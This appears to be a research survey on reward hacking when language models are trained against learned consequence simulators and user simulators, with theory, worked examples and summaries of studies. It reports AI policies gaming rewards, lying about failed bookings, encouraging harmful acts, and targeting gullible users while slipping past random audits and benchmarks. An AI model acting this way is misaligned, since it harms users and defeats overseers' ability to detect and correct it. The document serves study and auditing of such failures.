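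When errors are independent of utility, the effect of more optimization depends on how common extreme errors are. Gui and colleagues prove that if utility is bounded and errors are normally distributed, true utility keeps rising. With Laplace errors, which are extreme more often, true utility plateaus. With heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme more often still, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, and true utility returns to the average of unselected answers.

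If errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones, even normally distributed errors can make the highest-scoring answer worse than a randomly chosen one. In one of the artificial cases where this happened, the score's rank accuracy was still 0.83. Consequence simulators may well make larger errors on bad answers, because on a scale from −1 to 1, a simulator can overrate an answer worth −1 by as much as 2, but an answer worth 0.9 by only 0.1.

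Such declines were rare when Gui and colleagues examined real sets of answers scored by learned reward models, and all of them occurred in code generation. Those scores did not come from simulated consequences. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, reports that selection increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic predicted scores as n grew.

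### From selection to training

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and here the size of an overestimate matters more. If training perfectly maximized simulated reward minus the PPO penalty with weight λ, the final policy would be

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(S(y)/λ)

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but under this formula an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. In the same example, the formula gives much worse results. At λ = 3, the rare answers make up 12 percent of the policy's output and true utility is 0.18. At λ = 1, they make up 92 percent and true utility is −0.83. No λ that still gives the penalty real weight raises true utility above about 0.18, compared with 0.92 for the best n. If the rare answers scored 5 instead of 8, the best-of-100 results would change little, but true utility at λ = 1 would rise to 0.29.

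The formula also shows exactly when the decline starts. As a developer loosens the penalty, true utility changes at the rate

dU/d(1/λ) = Cov(S, U)

where the covariance is taken over answers from the current policy. More optimization makes real results worse once simulated reward and true utility are negatively correlated among the answers that the policy now writes. In the example, the correlation is 0.56 among the starting model's answers and −0.78 at λ = 1. A developer who validated the simulator only before training would see a healthy correlation.

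The penalty limits the KL divergence, the average log ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference copy's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the starting model. Such a policy raises its average reward by occasionally producing answers with enormous errors. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes true utility grow without limit.

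They add that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice, and that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. A consequence simulator that ends in a rating on a five-point scale therefore avoids that case, but it can still fail with finite scores, since a score of 8 was enough to ruin the example.

True utility can fall without rising first. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists four possible courses as optimization increases: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and an immediate decline. In the RLHS shopping experiments, Liang and colleagues found that true utility fell as training on immediate feedback progressed, which is closest to an immediate decline. With hindsight feedback, it rose throughout training. Either the simulator had no serious exploitable errors in that task, or training ended before the policy exploited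 them.

### An agent trained inside a learned game

In the best-known early demonstration, *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of a player moving at random in Take Cover, a game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They trained a neural network on these runs to predict what would happen next and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned copy of the game, scoring it by the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which optimized the simulated score just as reinforcement learning would.

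In early experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some runs. When a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. These movements worked only in the learned copy. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually reaches situations unlike the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong.

They also varied the temperature, which sets how randomly the learned game chooses what happens next.

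| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player moving at random scores about 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures did no better than chance despite near-perfect simulated scores.

In the first row, where the temperature is 0.10, the monsters never fire whatever the controller does. Almost any behaviour therefore earns a near-perfect score, so the controller has nothing to learn from training. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation, because there the controller had found particular movements that triggered the error.

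The controller also received the learned game's internal state as input, which made the game easier to manipulate. A language model trained on simulated consequences usually gets only the simulator's replies and scores, so it has to find errors by trial.

### When a simulator ranks policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) provides a general theory of such failures. It uses the standard framework of a Markov decision process, in which a policy chooses an action in each state, a transition model gives the probabilities of the next state, and every combination of state and action earns a reward. Let J_T(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when the transition model is T, with later rewards discounted by γ per step. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if the set of available policies contains some π and π′ for which

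J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is the real world and T′ is the simulator, the simulator ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

The earlier example of a television with unspecified resolution fits this definition. The true values of recommending nothing and recommending option C were 0 and −0.36, but the simulator scored them at 0 and +0.36. The definition is narrower than simulator exploitation because it leaves out errors that exaggerate a real improvement without changing the ranking.

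The main theorem concerns policy sets that contain an open set, meaning that around some policy, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another available policy. On such a set, if the simulated ranking of policies differs from the real one, at least one pair must be reversed, unless all the policies have the same simulated value or all have the same real value. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises simulated value and lowers real value, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings are identical. The theorem still applies if a developer allows only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

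Any case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking, in which a policy does well on a proxy reward and badly on the intended one. The restatement keeps the real transition model and constructs a false reward that ranks the wrong policy higher. However, some cases of reward hacking can't be restated as model exploitation. Suppose one reward function rewards only action 1 and another rewards only action 2. They rank policies differently, but neither depends on the next state, so no error in a transition model could produce the difference. Similarly, if an evaluator overrates charming answers regardless of what happens to the user, improving the outcome model won't fix the error.

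Small policy sets offer less reassurance for transition models than for rewards. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under mild conditions, any finite set of policies has a usable proxy reward that changes the true ranking without reversing any pair, for example by treating two unequal policies as tied. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same conditions don't guarantee this for transition models. Its counterexample has three policies that every possible transition model ranks in the same order, so the guarantee fails because no different ranking exists, even though no pair is exploitable. A developer choosing among three trained policies therefore can't rely on a general theorem, but this result doesn't suggest that the choice is especially dangerous.

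### One answer and many steps

This theory can be applied to a single piece of advice by treating the question as the state, the answer as the action and the consequence simulator as the transition model. The outcome must be a separate, later state where the reward arrives, because if the episode ended with the answer (γ = 0), the transition model would not affect the policy's value. A developer can instead average the simulated outcomes into a single score for the answer, in which case exploiting the same simulator error counts as reward hacking.

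For one answer and one outcome, if rewards range from 0 to 1 and the simulator misstates the probability of any event by at most δ, each answer's simulated expected reward is off by at most δ. An answer that leads another by more than 2δ in simulation is therefore also better in reality. In the example with option C, the simulator predicts that 63 percent of shoppers end up with an 8K television, but the true figure is 27 percent, so δ is 0.36. The bad recommendation's simulated lead is 0.18 on this scale, well below the 0.72 needed to guarantee that it is better in reality.

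When consequences unfold over many steps, errors add up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far ahead a simulation can look before large reversals become possible. With rewards from 0 to 1 at each step, no two policies can be reversed by more than ε under both the simulator and reality as long as

1/(1 − γ) ≤ H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. With γ = 0.9 it is 10, and total reward can range from 0 to 10. If δ is 0.01, the theorem rules out only reversals in which both gaps exceed 0.83. To rule out reversals in which both gaps exceed 0.1, δ would have to be about 0.001.

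Those values are already hard to achieve, and δ is the largest error over all states and actions, not the average. A simulator that is almost always right but completely wrong about one action has δ = 1, which shrinks the safe horizon to 1 + ε, barely more than a single step. No developer can measure the largest error over every possible answer, so the formula is more useful as a reason to distrust long simulations than as proof that a particular simulator is safe.

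The inevitability theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and it doesn't cover cases where the policy's input omits part of the situation, such as what a chatbot's customer wants. It also requires the set of reachable policies to contain an open set. A language model may not meet this condition, because it has far fewer adjustable weights than there are possible conversations. Most importantly, the theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists. The reversal may be tiny, or it may involve two policies that training would never come near.

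### Low average error does not ensure low regret

Training a predictor until its average error is very small may not be enough to ensure a good policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarizes a 2025 paper, written with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and three others, that explains why. The paper measures a policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. It calls a training distribution safe if every reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret.

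If the training distribution covers every possible answer, optimization is safe when the reward model's average error is low enough. But the less probable the rarest answers are, the lower that error must be, and with language the required level soon becomes unattainable. For any fixed error threshold, a distribution is unsafe if it gives too little weight to the answers of some bad policy. The reward model can be wrong about those answers while barely raising its average error, and optimization can then lead the policy to them.

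For example, suppose 1 answer in 10,000 has a true utility of −1 and a predicted reward of +1, and every other answer has 0 for both. The average absolute error is only 0.0002. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always gives the bad answer, so its regret is as large as possible.

A KL penalty gives limited protection. Under the formula for the ideal penalized policy, the bad answer makes up 1.5 percent of the output at λ = 0.2 and 69 percent at λ = 0.1. Because the change can be this abrupt, good results at one penalty setting are little evidence that a slightly weaker penalty will work. The paper proves more generally that a penalized policy can still have high regret if every prompt has some bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

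This is a worst-case result. A distribution counts as unsafe if just one possible reward model has a damaging error, and the paper does not estimate how likely training is to produce that model. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case. The result is another reason not to rely only on how well a consequence simulator agrees with people on conversations from the starting data.

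### How training methods expose the simulator's errors

DPO on fixed preference pairs uses the simulator only before training begins. The 10,000 training pairs in an RLHS task contain 20,000 conversations. If the simulator overrated 1 answer in 100, about 200 of these conversations would contain the error, and DPO would train the policy to prefer such answers. An error affecting 1 answer in a million would probably not appear, and the policy could not search for it.

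However, training on fixed pairs is not necessarily safer. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) points out that it can raise the probability of answers unlike any in the data, which have no preference labels. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compares methods that use only fixed pairs with methods that generate new answers during training. On four data sets of ordinary preferences, performance under both kinds of method rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Methods that generated new answers reached higher peaks and generally performed better at the same KL divergence.

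In the RLHS shopping task, by contrast, PPO ended with lower true utility than DPO when both used immediate feedback. These findings are compatible if optimizing the training signal more effectively improves results when the signal is mostly right and worsens them when it is mostly wrong.

When PPO uses a reward model, the policy can try as many new answers as training allows, but the reward model that scores them only imitates the simulator. The reward model will probably copy the simulator's common errors but may not copy its rare ones. In RLHS, the simulator never scored answers that the policy developed during training, so the results provide little evidence about how reliable a simulator remains when the policy can keep trying new answers on it.

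With live rollouts, the simulator scores new answers at every training step, and those scores determine which answers the policy writes next. Once the policy happens on an answer that the simulator overrates, it writes more like it, so the next batch is more likely to contain one that is even more overrated. This can happen even if the simulator scores no more answers than a fixed data set would contain.

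*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes live training for agents that carry out research tasks. A language model predicts the score that running the agent's solution would produce. The paper divides the model's error into random noise, which averages out over repeated predictions, and bias, which does not. It then bounds how far the trained policy remains from the best possible one with a sum of three terms. The first vanishes with more training. The second depends on noise and shrinks with smaller training steps. The third grows with the square of the largest bias, and neither more training nor smaller steps reduce it.

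For a consequence simulator, this means that running more rollouts per answer averages out chance variation between simulated outcomes but does not correct an error that the model repeats in every rollout. However, the bound is only an upper limit. It leaves open the possibility that training will stall short of the best policy, but it does not predict that real results will get worse. It also includes bias that is the same for every answer, even though such bias is harmless.

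The most direct evidence of a decline in the simulator's accuracy comes from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They trained a policy to propose changes to a language model's training. A second, frozen language model read records of real experiments and predicted how much each proposal would help, and the reward was based on this prediction. When the records stayed fixed, the predictor eventually ranked the policy's proposals less accurately than random guessing would.

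Lin and colleagues largely preserved the ranking by running some of the highest-rated proposals for real and adding the results to the predictor's records. After this, the average real gain on unseen tasks, for one of two broad types of language model, was 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with −7.94 for the untrained policy. Although the setting involves research proposals rather than people acting on advice, it tests a language model's predicted outcomes as a reward during training.

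Live simulation does not always lead to worse results. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text world models by Li and colleagues, describes a recurring failure called hallucination drift, in which an agent explores situations absent from the simulator's training data and the simulator's responses stop resembling any real environment. But the survey also cites Simia's developers, whose agents did better on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, after training in simulated environments than after training in the real ones. The survey suggests that the simulated responses may have been more consistent.

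*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) offers some evidence that a policy can score well without exploiting the simulator. After reinforcement learning with a language-model simulator, the researchers collected 441 pairs of plans written for the same prompt, one with a positive outcome score and one without. They asked the policy model which plan the scoring system would rate higher, and it could not reliably tell. They take this as a sign that the policy's discoveries were not simply a product of the simulator's preferences. But the test would miss exploitation that the policy cannot put into words, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not the policy can predict their scores.

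## Recognizing answers that succeed only in simulation

A policy that has learned to exploit its simulator writes different answers than it did before training, so an auditor can start with the transcripts. But a single transcript rarely shows whether an answer succeeds only in simulation, because an honest adviser may have written the same words for a good reason, and an answer that misleads a simulated person may mislead a real one just as easily.

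### Forms to look for

The table gives an invented example of each form. Every answer in it earns a high simulated reward.

| Form | Answer | In the simulation | In reality | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim that the outcome model accepts | "You can get a full refund on this train ticket until the day you travel." | The user's plans change, and the refund arrives. | The fare is non-refundable, and the user loses $90. | The policy learned an outdated fare rule long before this training. |
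| Reassurance | "Moles like yours are almost always harmless. You can stop worrying." | The user feels relieved, skips the doctor and rates the advice highly. | Most such users are fine, but a few get a late diagnosis. | The description fits a harmless mole, and a doctor would have said the same. |
| Failure the simulator cannot see | "Skip the primer and paint straight over the old gloss." | The room looks good on Sunday evening, when the simulation ends. | The paint peels within a year. | The user is moving out next month and wanted the quickest method. |
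| Phrasing that draws hints or early agreement | "That's everything I need. Shall I finalize the menu?" | The user replies, "Yes, but remember the nut allergy," and accepts the menu. | The user says yes, and the menu contains nuts. | A closing question saves time and gives people a chance to add something. |
| Different treatment of users who seem easy to please | To someone who writes "I trust you completely": "Quit the job, you'll find another." To someone who asks for evidence: "Save six months' pay first." | Both users are pleased. | The trusting user goes three months without income. | The two users differ in savings or prospects. |

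False claims are the easiest form to trace because they reappear in the simulated outcome. If a refund claimed in the answer arrives in the rollout, and no document given to the outcome model mentions one, the outcome model probably took it from the answer. An outdated fare rule would explain why the policy model makes the claim, but not why the claim became more common during training.

A reassuring answer can improve the user's predicted feelings without saying anything false, so an auditor can look for rollouts in which those feelings improve while the action and the facts stay the same. Simulated people respond to wording. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) reports that rewriting the context of online discussions shifted the opinions that language models simulated, but leaves open whether real opinions would shift too. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates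 in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulated changes of opinion with those of matched human participants. Some but not all models differed significantly from the participants, and the simulation became less accurate the further its starting opinions were from the human ones.

Hidden failures don't appear in the rollout, so an auditor has to consider what could go wrong after the simulation ends or outside what it records. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

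Simulated users give hints partly because developers supply them with information that the policy lacks. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user a summary of what it wanted from the conversation and did not show the summary to the assistant. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers volunteer all the relevant information at the start and keep cooperating when the assistant makes mistakes. Assistants completed up to 77.8 percent of tasks with simulated customers, but 63.6 percent with people. Training with such customers does little to teach a policy to ask for information it needs, such as whether a user has allergies.

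Simulated users may also agree with the assistant's errors. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a policy can then learn to win the simulator's approval without completing the task, a failure that *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls user-simulator hacking. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that, compared with participants in the United States, simulated users overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones.

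An auditor can't tell from one conversation whether a model treats users differently. The auditor needs to compare its answers to two users who have the same circumstances and differ only in how trusting they sound. If the recommended action differs, that needs an explanation, though a difference in tone may be harmless personalization.

### Simulator error or human weakness

Suppose a developer rewards the rating that a user gives on the Sunday evening after painting the room. Let M be the rating that real people would give at that moment. The gap between simulated reward S and true utility U then has two parts:

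S − U = (S − M) + (M − U)

The first bracket is simulator error. The second is the amount by which the chosen measure overrates the advice even when the measurements come from real people. If the advice would mislead real people in the same way as simulated ones, the simulator has predicted their response correctly and S equals M. The problem is then in the objective, since only growth in the first bracket is simulator exploitation in the strict sense.

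Suppose training raises S from 0.4 to 0.9 and M from 0.4 to 0.8, while U falls from 0.3 to −0.2. The gap between S and U grows by 1.0, of which simulator error accounts for only 0.1 and asking on Sunday evening accounts for 0.9. Making the simulated user more accurate would therefore help very little compared with asking for the rating a year later.

After deployment, a trick that works only on the simulator may fail because real people ignore it or find it odd, while one that exploits a human weakness keeps working. Making the simulated user more realistic can therefore remove the first kind of trick while training the policy to use the second.

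One component of a consequence simulator can be right about an answer while another is wrong. Real travellers may well believe the false claim about refunds and buy the ticket, so a simulated user who does the same could be accurate. But the railway will not pay, so an outcome model that predicts a refund is wrong.

Simulations can overstate or understate how people really respond. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites research in which simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who did not buy. In other work it cites, simulated readers exaggerated the effect of rewriting a headline, but raw model predictions recovered only 39 percent of the real effect in tests from the website Upworthy. A review of more than 100 simulation studies found that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are much less reliable about its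 size.

### Competing for simulated audiences

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies, and social-media posts based on news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source.

For each item, the policy wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read both, wrote their thoughts and chose one. Each had a short biography; one published example is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Simulated buyers saw only the two pitches, not the product description, and had to buy one. The simulation ended with that choice, so the experiment had a simulated user but no outcome model, and the buyers gave a form of immediate feedback.

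El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trained the policy to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback did the same and also trained the policy to predict the audience's written thoughts. Both made one pass over 1,024 items per task, which is mild optimization compared with repeated rounds of reinforcement learning.

GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items for problems. In sales, it looked for unfair or deceptive practices. The checks for disinformation asked whether a message contained any figure that was missing from the source. These are the results for text feedback, where a win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement over the untrained model:

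| Task and model | Win rate in simulation | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported figures | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |
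| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The rate increased most clearly in Qwen's social-media posts, where it nearly tripled and barely varied when GPT-4o repeated the check. In one post, the policy changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80. Populist language in the campaign speeches also increased, from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama.

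The sales result is much weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. The 14.0 percent rise is Llama's increase from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about 3 more deceptive pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o ran this check three times, and in two of the runs the rate was the same before and after training.

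El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Relative to the untrained models, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0 percent on average and populism by 19.3 percent. Llama's misrepresentation rate under text feedback increased from 2.44 to 3.58 percent. It was higher in all three runs, which is better evidence than the original sales result. But unsupported figures in campaign speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social-media posts fell slightly. Some of the original effects may therefore depend on how the developer describes the audience.

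It is also unclear how much of the increase in misrepresentation the audience's preferences caused. Fine-tuning a model on its own messages might make it less faithful to its source, whichever messages the audience liked. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would show whether this happens, but El and Zou report none. Qwen's sales results give some reason for concern, because rejection fine-tuning raised its misrepresentation rate from 0.91 to 1.43 percent while improving its win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

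In a test of the Llama sales model on real people, 38 participants made 925 choices between pitches from the untrained and trained models for 49 products. They preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2 percent of the time, close to the 55.9 percent that the simulation predicted. S and M therefore moved together on which pitch sells better. This supports the interpretation that the simulator predicted people's preferences accurately and the objective was at fault.

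But we can learn very little about false claims from 49 pitches. If 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches misrepresent the product, only about one of the 49 would. Even if such pitches won every comparison in the simulation, they could explain at most 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. The participants may simply have liked the trained model's style.

Better evidence would come from comparing pairs of pitches that differ only in a false claim. In one published example, the trained policy wrote that a watch case had "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description did not mention silicone. Researchers could show simulated and real buyers the pitch with and without the silicone claim. About 400 independent choices would measure the human preference to within five percentage points. If both groups chose the pitch with the claim equally often, the simulator would have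 predicted the buyers' preference correctly. To find out whether the claim harmed anyone, researchers would also need to know what the case was made of and ask buyers again after delivery.

### Pleasing simulated users

A year earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained policies more intensively on simulated ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as both the policy and the simulated user, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the policy held new conversations, and the team updated it using the highest-rated sixteenth as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

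They built about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

- In *therapy-talk*, users describe a harmful habit and want encouragement.
- In *booking-assistance*, the assistant tries to make a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see.
- In *action-advice*, users ask whether to try something risky, such as smoking.
- In *political-questions*, users reveal their political views through the way they ask.

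Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. One policy encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling problem to take medication from work and sell it. In the booking-assistance setting, policies falsely confirmed bookings or talked users out of making them.

The team then changed therapy-talk so that only some users would reward harmful encouragement. These "gameable" users had descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2 percent of users, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour among them while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else.

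Williams and colleagues tested whether the policy was responding to the word "gullible" rather than learning from feedback. They removed the references to gullibility and gave the two groups different favourite colours, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The policy learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than before. In another control, both groups began with identical messages, so the policy could tell them apart only from their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others. Both controls used an even mix of the two groups.

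Random sampling can miss misbehavior that a policy directs only at certain users. If the policy misbehaves only with the 2 percent of users who are gameable, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13 percent chance of including no gameable users. Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not reveal the problem either. With 2 percent gameable users, the trained policy scored about the same as the original model.

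The behaviour can also change form when developers try to suppress it. In the booking-assistance task, when a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the policy stopped lying about completed bookings but more often nudged users away from booking. An auditor who searched only for false confirmations would have concluded that the problem was gone.

Whether these policies exploited simulator error depends on the setting. In booking-assistance, a real customer could not see the failed booking either and might well be pleased until they arrived at the theatre. So the simulator's prediction of the immediate rating is plausible, and the flaw is in the objective, which ignores what happens next. Similarly, Liang and colleagues found that real shoppers at first rated the misleading chatbot about as highly as the honest one.

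Therapy-talk is harder to classify because the team chose which simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. They argue that a small minority of real people would do the same. If so, the simulator represents that minority accurately, and the policy would target them too. Real users' ratings of similar conversations could show how common such people are, but the study had no real participants, partly for ethical reasons.

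Action-advice is the closest to a consequence simulator. A model estimated how likely the user was to take the harmful action, and the simulation then determined whether they did. It assumed that users who took the action had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. The policy learned to leave out the risks, and many more users took the harmful action. The policy thus steered towards an outcome that the simulator overrated because of an error the researchers had built in on purpose. The experiment therefore shows that training can find and exploit such an error, but not how often a simulator would contain one by accident.

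### What followed

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) measured separately how often a model lied and how often its lies succeeded. Training the model on conversations graded for deception could make its lies in control conversations more successful without clearly making it lie more often. An auditor who only counted false claims could miss this change. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO produced no clear change in behaviour, but such a short run does not show that longer training would be safe. GPT-5.1 graded the conversations for both training and evaluation, so some of the apparent success may reflect its particular judgments.

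*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* uses a record of past legal loopholes to help diagnose such answers. The study rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes, and simulated what different plans would earn under them. The simulator matched each plan to actions from a fixed list and applied fixed rules to them. The trained policy found 61 percent of the known loopholes without being told to look for any, and 91 percent of its strategies matched a known loophole.

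People had found the same loopholes in the real world, which suggests that the policy was exploiting the rules and not just the simulator. The simulator may still have made some errors, since human annotators accepted only 89.8 percent of the sampled actions that it had inferred from the plans. Because the researchers chose regulations with documented loopholes, the match is little evidence of how accurately the simulator would score a strategy that nobody had tried.

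Suh and colleagues provide the clearest contrast with *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, in conversations with different simulated users, keeping the judges, scoring instructions and initial assistant the same. One simulated user was a language model simply told to play a person. Training with it increased the simulated reward, but the 283 participants in a study preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

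When the team instead used a simulated user fine-tuned on real people's messages, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 58.1 percent of the time. It also won 57.3 percent of direct comparisons with the assistant trained on the role-playing user. Only the simulated user had changed, so its behaviour must account for the difference.

With the role-playing user, S rose while M barely moved, as we would expect from simulator error. Suh and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between the simulated conversations and real ones, so the assistant may have learned habits that help only with cooperative, articulate users, rather than a recognizable trick. The participants rated the assistants but did not report the results of following their advice, so the study measured M but not U.

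## Using what is known about reward models and human raters

Few researchers have trained a language model against a consequence simulator and then checked the results with real people. Many more have studied training against reward models, language-model judges and human raters. Developers can apply many of the general patterns from those studies to consequence simulators, but few of the specific numbers.

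### Overoptimization of a reward model

Measuring overoptimization requires the true value of many answers at many points in training, and collecting these values from people is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true values. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

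They measured the distance between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀ by their KL divergence, averaged over prompts x:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

The divergence is 0 when π and π₀ are identical. If π₀ gives an answer one time in 100 and π always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n selection, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 3.6 nats for n = 100.

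With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score over the starting policy:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold at the start, because its slope there is infinite.

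Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Whatever the constants, the formulas fix how much of the peak gain remains at a given multiple of the peak's KL divergence:

| KL divergence | Best-of-n, share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning, share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak's | 75% | 85% |
| The peak's | 100% | 100% |
| Four times the peak's | 0% | 61% |
| Nine times the peak's | −300% | −30% |

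Stopping too early is therefore much cheaper than stopping too late, at least where these curves apply.

Optimizing against larger proxies produced higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same data didn't give the improvement that came from using four times as much data. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

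Reinforcement learning with PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so a developer can't take a KL limit that was safe for best-of-n and apply it to PPO. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

These findings cover only part of what can go wrong in RLHS. When RLHS uses PPO, a reward model learns to imitate the simulator's judgments, so the simulator takes the place of the gold model. The curves would then describe how the simulator's ratings of a policy's answers fall, not how the answers stop helping people. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it does not capture any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. When a consequence simulator supplies the labels, that mismatch includes all of the simulator's errors. Running the simulator on the policy's latest answers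 would reveal that the policy has overoptimized the reward model, but not that it has exploited the simulator.

### What more data can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

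σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the minimum limits how much a policy can gain by moving a distance K from its starting point. The second reflects the data's limited coverage. M comparisons include at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contains no information about the rest. The best of N independent draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so extra data soon helps little. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37 percent.

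They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. When the labels had no noise, the peak gold reward closely followed √(log M), with R² between 0.97 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise changed a third of the labels.

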